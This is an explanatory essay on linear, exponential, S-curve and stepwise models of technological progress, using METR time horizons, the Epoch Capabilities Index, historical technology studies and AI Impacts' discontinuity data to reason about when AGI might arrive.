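# Linear progress, S-curves and breakthroughs in technology, and what they imply for when AGI arrives

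## What shapes can progress take, and what is being measured?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Forecasts of when it will arrive usually extrapolate from past improvement in AI systems. This requires an assumption about the shape of progress, which may be steady, compound, accelerate, level off or come in jumps. The forecast date depends heavily on which shape the forecaster assumes.

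Suppose two forecasters agree that the best AI system could handle half-hour office tasks four months ago and can handle one-hour tasks now. They also agree to call AGI the first system that can handle a 40-hour working week in any desk job. The first forecaster reads the record as a doubling every four months and expects AGI in a little under two years. The second reads it as a gain of half an hour every four months and expects AGI in 26 years. A third forecaster, who thinks the present method will stop improving at 20 hours, would not expect AGI at all unless researchers find another method.

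These numbers are invented, but published opinions differ about as much. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites two essays from April 2025 as starkly contrasting views: *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *AI as Normal Technology* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Such disagreement is partly about the shape of the curve and partly about what the curve measures. For example, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the best-known charts greatly overstate the length of the tasks AI can accomplish in real research work.

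### The shapes and the processes behind them

Linear progress adds the same amount in every period, as when a crew lays one kilometre of track a week. If y is the quantity, t is time and y' is the rate of change, then y' = a for some constant a, and y = y0 + a t, where y0 is the starting value. The percentage growth of a linear quantity falls over time, because each new kilometre is a smaller share of the track already laid.

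Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage. The rate of change is proportional to the size already reached, y' = k y, which gives y = y0 e^(kt) and a constant doubling time of about 0.69/k. Savings at compound interest grow like this, and so do bacteria with enough food. Technology could grow this way through reinvestment, if a better product earns more money and that money pays for a proportionally larger effort on the next one.

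Growth is superexponential when the doubling time keeps getting shorter. This requires the quantity to raise its own percentage growth rate. A simple form is y' = k y^(1+c), with c above zero, where each doubling takes 2^(−c) times as long as the one before. With c = 1 and a first doubling of four months, the next doublings take two months, one month and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a curve of this form can describe growth for a period but must stop fitting before the date when it reaches infinity. Milder superexponential curves never reach infinity. The feedback that forecasters have in mind is usually AI that helps to build better AI.

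An S-curve, or sigmoid, grows ever faster and then ever more slowly towards a ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

y' = k y (1 − y/L)

Here k is the growth rate the quantity would have without a ceiling, and L is the ceiling. The term in brackets slows growth as the quantity approaches L. At one hundredth of the ceiling the term equals 0.99, and growth is practically exponential. At half the ceiling it equals 0.5, so the percentage growth rate has fallen to half of k. The curve reaches its inflection point here, where it stops speeding up and starts slowing down. At nine tenths of the ceiling the percentage growth rate is only a tenth of k. The solution is y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t0))), where t0 is the date of the inflection point.

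In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain that S-curves typically arise when a self-reinforcing process weakens beyond a certain point. A population grows until it approaches the number its habitat can feed, and an epidemic grows until it runs short of people to infect. They also stress that real processes need not follow the logistic formula, in which the relative growth rate falls linearly as y rises. The Gompertz curve, another common S-curve, has its inflection point at about 37% of the ceiling, and its growth is more drawn out after that point than before it.

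Stepwise progress consists of rare advances with little between them. The level y at time t is the starting level y0 plus the sum of all jumps up to then. If jumps arrive at random, on average n a year with an average gain of J, the expected path is a straight line with slope nJ, and it can take a long record to tell stepwise progress from steady progress. A discontinuity is a single advance far above the earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if the trend was 2 units a year, a sudden gain of 20 units is a ten-year discontinuity. A breakthrough is a new method that allows improvements that refining the old method would not have achieved. It need not cause a discontinuity, since the new method may at first perform worse than the old one and overtake it gradually.

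Several S-curves in a row can also add up to something close to a long exponential, with each curve coming from a new method that takes over as the previous one levels off.

### Performance, inputs and diffusion

The claim that "AI is on an S-curve" is incomplete until the speaker names a quantity, such as performance, inputs or diffusion. Performance is what the best system can do. Inputs are the money, computing power, data and researchers used to build it. Diffusion is the spread of an existing technology among its possible users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes a similar distinction within the laboratory between the inputs to AI research, the research process, and the resulting model capabilities.

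Performance, inputs and diffusion can each level off without the others. Diffusion must eventually do so because adoption cannot exceed 100% of possible users, so a flat adoption curve is not evidence that the technology has stopped improving. Inputs level off when investors won't spend more, but performance can keep rising if researchers learn to get more out of the same chips. Each doubling of inputs may also add the same amount to performance. Inputs would then grow exponentially while performance rose in a straight line, and two people who each looked at only one of the charts could disagree about whether progress was accelerating.

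At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, performance recently seems to have begun improving faster than inputs can explain. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of its own successors), METR found that Anthropic's test scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out more computing power as the cause. Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version, so outsiders have to take part of the analysis on trust.

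Whether progress looks like a step or an acceleration can depend on which models count as candidates for "the best system". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who counts only public models can defend the view that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and then continued at the same rate as before. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule out that view and leave acceleration as the remaining one.

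### Two measures of performance

Much of the argument about AI's trajectory rests on two measures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, METR, 2025) introduced the first, the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

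METR obtains the number in stages. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed; where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates. It then has the AI system attempt each task several times. Next it fits a curve for the probability of success p as a function of the human time t:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log2(t)

A more capable system has a higher α, and β describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the t at which p equals one half, so its logarithm is α/β. This fitted curve is also logistic, but it relates success to task length rather than to time, so it implies nothing about whether progress over time is S-shaped.

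Time horizons are measured by how long tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A system's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where poor perception limits the systems.

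METR's suite also ran short of hard tasks. In May 2026 METR began to warn that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in November it added far longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

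Naam objects that AI agents do worse on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, far below what METR's chart would suggest. The effect on AGI dates depends on whether this gap stays constant. If the time horizon on real work stays eight times shorter than on METR's tasks, real work lags by three doublings, or one year at a doubling time of four months, and the shape of the curve is unchanged. Naam claims that the gap is widening, which would mean that real-world progress follows a slower curve.

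The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research institute Epoch AI combines statistically from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI currently uses 41 of them. The index rests on one formula:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that is steep when the benchmark's problems are all about equally hard. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A computer finds the values that best fit all known scores together. Because many models have been tested on several benchmarks, easy and hard benchmarks can be placed on one scale. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the index has no maximum.

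### How the scale changes the shape

A time horizon of 1 hour that doubles every four months reaches 8 hours after one year and 64 hours after two. On an ordinary axis the curve bends sharply upwards, because the horizon grows by 7 hours in the first year and 56 in the second. On a logarithmic axis it is a straight line, because every doubling takes up the same height. Epoch AI noted that when the ECI was launched, 5 points on it corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. If that ratio held, the ECI would rise by a steady 15 points a year, so the same progress would look linear on an ECI chart and rapidly accelerating on a horizon chart with an ordinary axis.

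Percentage scores distort progress in another way, because they have to flatten at 100%. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which means the top models all score near full marks and the test no longer separates them. Some of Epoch's data for three mathematics benchmarks follow. GSM8K has school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME has competition problems for strong high-school students, and FrontierMath has much harder problems in advanced mathematics. A dash means Epoch's table has no score.

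| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96 | 11% | – | – |
| Llama 2-70B | 117 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129 | – | 6% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64k thinking) | 139 | – | 58% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 150 | – | 91% | 27% |

GPT-4 scored near the maximum on GSM8K but near zero on OTIS Mock AIME. Someone who followed only GSM8K would have seen AI progress stall in 2023, when models had barely begun to improve on OTIS Mock AIME. Epoch's formula produces this pattern even if a model's capability, C_m, rises by the same amount every month, because σ turns that steady rise into an S-curve in test scores.

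To see the size of the effect, suppose the best model scores 5% on an invented test when it comes out and 50% ten months later, and that ability rises by the same amount every month. Epoch's formula then gives scores of about 19% after five months, 81% after fifteen, 95% after twenty and 99.7% after thirty. The score gains 45 points in each of the first two ten-month periods but fewer than 5 in the third, although ability rises equally in all three. After that, the score has almost no room to rise, however much the models improve.

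### Does capability have a natural unit?

Progress is accelerating if the latest gain is larger than an earlier one over the same length of time. Gains can only be compared if one unit represents the same amount everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Probably no measure of general capability has this property, and if none does, the question of whether AI capability "really" grows linearly or exponentially has no answer.

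Hours look like the best candidate, since they have a true zero and employers pay for them. But Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours, was twice that of the previous leader, which had come out only two months before. If an hour of horizon were a unit of capability, those two months would have contributed as much as the entire earlier history of AI. Few people would accept that. (The estimate is also very rough, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.)

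Counting doublings removes the absurdity, but the doublings are not equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and used the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on how long it takes a human. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult than shorter ones. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

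Epoch AI presents the ECI as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this follows from the choice of σ. A different function with a similar shape could fit the benchmark scores about as well and would stretch some intervals and squeeze others. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because adding tests in areas where recent models are strong can make the newest gains look larger. Similarly, psychologists can rank people by IQ, but whether the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 is a matter of convention.

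A scale on which past data have fallen along a straight line is still a sensible tool for prediction, even if its unit has no deeper meaning. People measured temperature usefully long before they had a theory of it. METR defends its exponential trend on similar grounds, because for models released from 2019 to March 2025 an exponential fitted the horizon data much better than a linear or a hyperbolic curve (the superexponential form above with c = 1). That supports a forecast of the horizon, but not the claim that intelligence or usefulness is doubling at the same pace.

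The objection does not apply to forecasts tied to a concrete threshold. Suppose the question is when an AI system will complete, without help, 80% of the research tasks at OpenAI that take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI put the figure at 13% in March 2026 and 35% in October. Replotting that record in logarithms, index points or any other unit that keeps the systems in the same order does not change the day the threshold is crossed. Forecasters still need a curve to predict that day, and different curves will give different days, but the prediction can turn out wrong, unlike a claim about the growth of capability in general. AGI is a threshold of this kind only when its definition specifies the tasks, the success rate and the systems that count. Two forecasts that define AGI differently may differ by years even if they agree about the curve.

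## Have past technologies followed S-curves?

Predicting when an AI system will cross a given threshold requires choosing a curve, and the textbook choice for a single technology is the S-curve. Its best-known advocate is Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant who described it in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). Foster compared a technology's performance with the effort firms put into improving it. At first, effort yields little improvement because engineers are still learning how the technology works and many experiments fail. Once they have solved the main problems, the same effort yields much more, until the technology nears a physical limit and the gains shrink again. Meanwhile, a rival technology has started its own S-curve. It usually performs worse at first, so established firms tend to ignore it until it overtakes their own technology.

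*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) reviews several explanations for the late slowdown. The simplest is physical limits. For example, an incandescent bulb gives more light per watt if its filament is hotter, but a filament that is too hot melts. Devendra Sahal proposed in 1981 that technologies run into limits of scale and complexity. A machine that improves by adding parts, for instance, can end up with too many to work well together. Lee Fleming suggested in 2001 that engineers use up the good combinations of existing components, so later combinations bring smaller gains. A technology can also stop improving because firms abandon it, each leaving partly because others have left.

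These causes imply different forecasts. More money will not move a physical limit, but a technology that slowed for lack of investment may speed up again when investment returns. Belief in the S-curve could even produce one, if managers move engineers away from technologies they think have matured. *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (Sood and Tellis, 2004) raised the question of whether the curve is a law or a self-fulfilling prophecy. Exponential trends may be self-fulfilling too. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore suggested that chip makers invested heavily because they were racing to achieve the performance that Moore's law predicted.

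### Steps instead of a smooth curve

Sood and Tellis's working paper covered 23 technologies, and in 2005 they published results for 14 technologies in four markets. These results contradicted the single S-curve, because performance typically stayed level for a long time and then rose sharply, more than once in a technology's life. The performance paths of some rival technologies crossed several times and others never crossed, whereas in Foster's account the new technology starts below the old one, crosses it once and stays ahead. Computer monitors crossed repeatedly. Liquid crystal displays first surpassed cathode ray tubes in resolution in 1996, the tubes regained the lead for a few years, and liquid crystal overtook them for good in 2001.

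Sood and colleagues then tested whether a model built on steps would also predict better. For each technology they recorded the best product on sale each year, judged by the attribute that mattered most to buyers, such as light per watt for lamps or bytes per square inch for storage. Their data covered 25 technologies in six markets, or 804 technology-years (one technology followed for one year).

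Their model, Step And Wait, assumes that performance is flat between sudden improvements. It has one equation for the size of the next step and another for the wait before it:

expected step = M × a × exp(effects of other variables)

expected wait = K × b × exp(effects of other variables)

M and K are the same for all technologies, while a and b capture how large a particular technology's steps tend to be and how long its waits tend to last. The other variables include the year the technology came out, its order of entry into the market, the number of competing technologies, and its own earlier steps and waits. To make a forecast, one keeps performance at its latest level for the expected wait, adds the expected step, and repeats. The forecast relies mostly on the technology's own record if that record is long, and on data from the other technologies if it has no record.

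The fitted steps vary widely in size and frequency. Magnetic storage improved by about 42% every 15 months on average, and incandescent bulbs by about 12% every 20 years. Newer technologies tended to have larger steps and shorter waits between them. Technologies with more competitors had smaller steps and longer waits, perhaps because the competitors split the available money and researchers.

Sood and colleagues fitted Step And Wait and eight alternatives to all but the last five years of each technology's data, then used them to predict those five years. The table gives each model's median error, first using only past performance and then with the other variables added. The errors are in natural logarithms, so 0.13 means the forecast was typically off by about 14%, and 0.45 by about 57%. The Bass model comes from research on how products spread among buyers, and the Gupta model from research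 on shopping.

| Model | Assumed path | Error, performance only | Error, with other variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | Steps | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | Flat | 0.24 | – |
| Gupta | Steps | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II | Steps | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Exponential | Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |
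| Regression on yearly changes | None fixed | – | 0.55 |

Step And Wait had the lowest median error and was the best model, or tied for best, on 10 of the 25 technologies. The logistic curve was best or tied on five and the exponential on one. But the forecast that nothing would change beat every model except Step And Wait. For the median technology, steps were about four and a half years apart, so a five-year test would often contain only one step or none, which favors models that predict little change. The result is good evidence about the next few years of a technology but much weaker evidence about the next twenty. For LED lighting, every forecast was off by a factor of three or more.

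The way progress is recorded also makes steps more likely to appear in the data. A record stays where it is until someone beats it, and Sood and colleagues assumed that no small improvements happened in between. The length of the flat periods is therefore more informative than their existence. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) studied 6.8 million solutions to 6,700 tasks, in fields ranging from materials discovery and AI to Formula 1 racing. They found that waits between records are heavy-tailed, meaning that very long waits are much more common than they would be if records arrived at random at a constant average rate. Most steps are modest, but AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* lists rare ones equal to a century of progress at the earlier rate.

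In the study, only fibre-optic and wireless data transfer improved at about the rate of Moore's law or faster. Moore originally described the number of components on a chip, but people now apply the law to many technologies, usually as a doubling of performance every 18 months. Magnetic storage took 28 months to double, although Kryder's law, a popular rule for hard disks, puts the doubling time at 13 months. Incandescent bulbs improved by about 2% a year, so they would take 35 years to double.

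### The case for steady exponentials

Other researchers have found that exponential curves describe technology well. They use Moore's law in a looser sense, in which the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year and the percentage can be anything:

cost = B e^(−mt)

B is the starting cost, t is time and m is the rate of decline. The main alternative comes from Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aeroplanes in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost depends on x, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

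cost = B x^(−w)

Each doubling of x then cuts the cost by the same percentage, however long the doubling takes. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both laws and four others on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. It used hindcasting, which means fitting each law to the data up to a past date and comparing the forecast with what happened next, and repeated this for every possible date. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times more between technologies than between laws.

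The two laws perform alike because production has usually grown exponentially. If x grows at a constant rate g, Wright's law turns into Moore's law with m = wg. For example, Nagy and colleagues estimated that solar panel production doubles roughly every three years. If the price falls by 10% a year, it falls by about 27% with each doubling of production, and one cannot tell from the data whether time or production is responsible. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law's forecast has a large error, the other's usually has an error of the same sign and similar size.

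If production suddenly grew faster or slower, costs would respond under Wright's law but not under Moore's law. AI forecasters must similarly choose whether to extrapolate capability as a function of time or of the resources that go into it. Past technologies offer little help with this choice, because Nagy and colleagues found too few cases of non-exponential production growth to tell the two laws apart.

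Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, looked at how far wrong such forecasts go. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so that each year's value equals last year's plus a constant trend plus a random shock. Shocks do not cancel out in this model, and an unusually good or bad year shifts the whole future path. In its simplest version, the average squared error grows with the number of years ahead, h, roughly in proportion to

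h + h²/m

where m here is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The h term comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the h²/m term from having estimated the trend imperfectly. With m = 5 the sum is 10 for a five-year forecast and 100 for a twenty-year one. The typical error is the square root of this, so it roughly triples.

They tested the formula on 53 technologies, making about 6,400 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. The errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula implies, but they were larger than in its simplest version because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After allowing for this, Farmer and Lafond could attach probabilities to forecasts. They expected the price of solar modules, which had fallen by about 10% a year, to keep falling, but gave a roughly 5% chance that it would be higher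 in 2030 than in 2013.

Farmer and Lafond's sample favours technologies that improved steadily. They started with 66 technologies and removed 13, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, because these showed no statistically significant improvement. Many of the remaining series are short (much of the chemical data stops in the early 1970s), so they may cover only the early part of an S-curve, which looks exponential. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons of more than 11 years. This is consistent with some of the technologies approaching a ceiling, but data at that range are sparse, and Farmer and Lafond do not make this claim.

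### How both findings can be right

Part of the disagreement is about what "Moore's law" means. Sood and colleagues rejected the claim that most technologies double in performance every 18 months, and Farmer and Lafond's data support them, since the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year and the cost of milk by about 2%. But Sood and colleagues also fitted exponentials with a separate rate for each technology. Without the other variables, these gave the largest errors in the table, so the difference in definition can't fully explain the disagreement.

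The studies also differed in how broadly they defined a technology. Sood and colleagues tracked liquid crystal, plasma and cathode ray displays separately, while a cost series for transistors covers several successive designs and manufacturing processes that served the same function. When one method stops improving, another may still be improving, so the best available performance or price changes more smoothly than that of any single method.

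Cost also tends to move more smoothly than performance. The best performance on sale improves only when a better product comes out, while a factory can save a little money every month on a product that doesn't change. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. The two measures can also improve at different rates. Magnetic storage took 28 months to double in density, but in Farmer and Lafond's data the cost of hard disk storage halved about every 14 months. The two series cover different periods, which may explain some of the gap.

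Finally, progress that comes in steps can look smooth over a long period. A technology that improves by 42% in a single step every 15 months doesn't improve in most months, but its progress looks almost straight on a 30-year chart with a logarithmic axis. Forecasters have to account for the steps when predicting next year, but can mostly ignore them when predicting 2040. For the same reason, a year or two without improvement in AI would be weak evidence that the technology had reached its ceiling.

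### Stacked S-curves

To see how successive S-curves can add up to a long exponential, suppose that a new technology arrives every ten years, and each has ten times the ceiling of the last. The ceilings are 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the technologies reach half of them in years 5, 15, 25 and 35. Each follows the logistic formula with k = 1 a year. The best available performance in those four years is 5, 50, 500 and 5,000, which is exponential growth with a doubling time of three years. Between years 15 and 25, however, progress is very uneven:

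| Year | Technology with ceiling 100 | Technology with ceiling 1,000 | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 17 | 88 | 0.3 | 88 |
| 19 | 98 | 2.5 | 98 |
| 21 | 99.8 | 18 | 99.8 |
| 23 | 99.97 | 119 | 119 |
| 25 | 100 | 500 | 500 |

Someone who looked only at the best available technology in year 21 would see a gain of less than 2% in two years and might conclude that progress was over. The next technology would already be growing more than sevenfold every two years, but it would still be far behind.

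The long-run growth rate depends on how much higher each ceiling is and how often new technologies arrive. If each ceiling is R times the last, then

doubling time = interval between technologies × log 2 / log R

The steepness of the individual curves doesn't affect the long-run growth rate. If each ceiling were only twice as high as the last, the doubling time in the example would be ten years instead of three. If each new technology added 100 to the ceiling instead of multiplying it, long-run growth would be linear. If each one multiplied the ceiling by the same factor but they arrived at ever shorter intervals, growth would be superexponential. Computing may have been closer to superexponential growth over long periods. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technologies improved superexponentially, and conclude that Moore's law is a reasonable approximation only over short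 spans.

Computer chips are a real example of stacking. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) examined the number of transistors per square millimetre on the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, using data from Fairchild Semiconductor and Intel. They first fitted two exponential phases, with doubling times of 17 and 33 months, but density after 1999 was well above the fitted line. A series of six S-curves fitted better, even after a statistical penalty for the extra complexity. In each S-curve, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. Burg and Ausubel link most of the curves to particular inventions, such as a new type of transistor in the 1960s and ultraviolet lithography in the 1990s.

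A model with six S-curves is flexible enough to follow many irregular paths, and two S-curves fitted the same data nearly as well, so the exact number of waves is doubtful. It is also unclear whether the waves belong to six technologies or one. Every chip in the series consisted of silicon transistors. Someone who calls each wave a new technology can say that they all followed S-curves, and someone who calls the whole series one technology can say that it did not. The same ambiguity affects AI, where people disagree about whether a new training method starts a new curve or continues the old one. (Some forecasters have fitted a related model to AI data, in which several S-curves multiply each other.)

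The stacking argument therefore cannot guarantee that an exponential will continue, because successors with higher ceilings have to keep arriving on time. In the example above, if the technology with a ceiling of 10,000 came ten years late, the best available performance would stay near 1,000 for about 14 years. A successor may also depend on things outside the technology itself, as electric cars depend on charging stations. Knowledge at Wharton's *What makes emerging technologies click* describes how Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor studied these outside dependencies, as well as the rival technologies, to explain why some replacements are quick and others take decades.

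Successor technologies also need funding. Burg and Ausubel write that each new wave of chips required exponentially growing investment in research and development, and chip makers could afford it because they had years of sales from each generation. Anyone who extrapolates exponential growth in AI capability for another decade assumes that researchers will keep finding better methods and that investors will keep funding them as they become more expensive.

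Jets kept the airspeed record rising after propeller aircraft levelled off. In 1913 the official record for aeroplanes was about 204 km/h, and by 1939 a propeller-driven Messerschmitt had raised it to 755 km/h. Propellers were then close to a physical limit, because they lose efficiency when the tips of their blades approach the speed of sound. Piston-engined aircraft have gained only about another 100 km/h since. Jets started a new curve, with a Gloster Meteor reaching 976 km/h in 1945 and an SR-71 Blackbird, an American spy plane, reaching 3,530 km/h in 1976. Speed doubled about every 14 years in the propeller period and every 17 years in the jet period, so the change of engine barely shows in the long-run trend.

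No crewed jet has officially beaten the Blackbird's record. Air friction heats an aircraft severely at such speeds, but engineers had already shown that faster flight was possible. The X-15, an experimental rocket plane dropped from a bomber, reached about 7,270 km/h in 1967. There were few customers for anything like it. Satellites could take the photographs that spy planes used to take, missiles could do much of the work of fast bombers, and most airline passengers preferred cheap tickets to supersonic flights. A forecaster in 1976 who extended the jet trend by 50 years would have predicted about 28,000 km/h for 2026, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

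## How often has technology jumped ahead of its trend?

The switch from propellers to jets barely changed the long-run trend in airspeed, but other technological records have risen in a single step by as much as the earlier trend would have added in several centuries. If AI can progress like that, AGI could arrive long before extrapolating the past trend would suggest. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020), Katja Grace and colleagues looked for past jumps to learn how likely one is in AI.

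They compare each new record with the trend before it. Dividing the gain by the earlier yearly progress gives the number of years that the gain would normally have taken. They then subtract the years that really passed:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / (earlier progress per year) − years since the last value

In their example, the last known value was 600 units and progress had been running at 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development reached 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values.

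A record that only brings a technology back to its earlier trend does not count as a jump. In an example from AI Impacts (2019), a century without progress is followed by a century's worth at once, and the formula scores this as zero. The study excludes jumps worth less than ten years of progress and calls those worth at least 100 years large. A researcher also judges whether each jump is clear, meaning that no plausible continuation of the earlier trend would have reached the new value.

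The team examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. They found 88 jumps of ten years or more, which came from 63 events. Only ten events caused a clear jump of more than 100 years:

| Event | Record | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 2,100 |
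| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | about 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | about 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
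| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one clear jump of this size. On average, such jumps contributed about 14% of a trend's total progress. In the trends that had one, they contributed 38%.

Several of the jumps occurred because a technology had to pass a threshold before it could enter the record. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but at first none could fly the 1,600 miles or so across the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' first aircraft had a top speed of about 30 mph, which the fastest liners averaged by 1909. With enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. By 1919 an aeroplane had the range, and it crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner,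 so sixteen years of gradual improvement appeared as a single jump in the record for transatlantic speed.

Missiles had a similar threshold. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs a starting speed of roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic by even the shortest route. AI Impacts points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this jump.

How far nuclear weapons jumped ahead of the trend in explosives depends on the assumed shape of that trend. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT for the same weight. With these rounded figures, the bomb came about 5,600 years early if the earlier trend was exponential, and about three million years early if it was linear. These figures measure energy per weight. AI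 Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, although its evidence on costs is weak.

Some famous inventions did not jump even ten years ahead of the trend on the measures that AI Impacts checked. Penicillin did not bring down US syphilis deaths that far ahead of trend. Doctors already had an effective drug, and penicillin's main advantage was being much less unpleasant to take. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend in earlier entries, though the contest had run for just two years before that, which is little to extrapolate from. Chess programs improved so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out.

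### How far to trust these rates

Grace and colleagues deliberately looked for jumps. They collected about 90 suggestions, mostly by asking people for examples and offering a bounty, and partly by searching for images of abrupt graphs. The 32% is therefore roughly an upper limit for technology in general, though they may have missed jumps in the trends they examined over fairly short periods.

Sparse data can show jumps that never happened. In the figures for cotton gins, which separate cotton fibre from its seeds, two obscure machines from 1747 and 1788 each appear to be more than 1,000 years ahead of the trend. Eli Whitney's famous gin of 1793 is only 10 to 25 years ahead. The most likely explanation is that few records of earlier machines survive. Requiring a jump to be clear removes most such cases. Only 14 of the 39 jumps of at least 100 years met this requirement.

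The results for ships depend on which curve the researchers fit. With linear or exponential trends, the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped more than ten years ahead of the trend in tonnage eleven times between 1637 and 1876, and in weight six times. With a hyperbolic trend, whose doubling time keeps shrinking, all of these jumps disappear. The lead of the Great Eastern, a passenger ship about five times as heavy as any before it, falls from 400 years to 11 or 13.

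That does not make the hyperbola the right curve. It fits well partly because the researchers could choose it after seeing the data, and it implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s. The Great Eastern was built so close to that date that it could hardly have been more years ahead of the curve than it was. It ran at a loss for years, and about four decades passed before anyone built a larger ship. A forecaster who trusted the hyperbola before 1860 would have had only the Great Eastern's small jump to explain, but would have forecast the following decades very badly.

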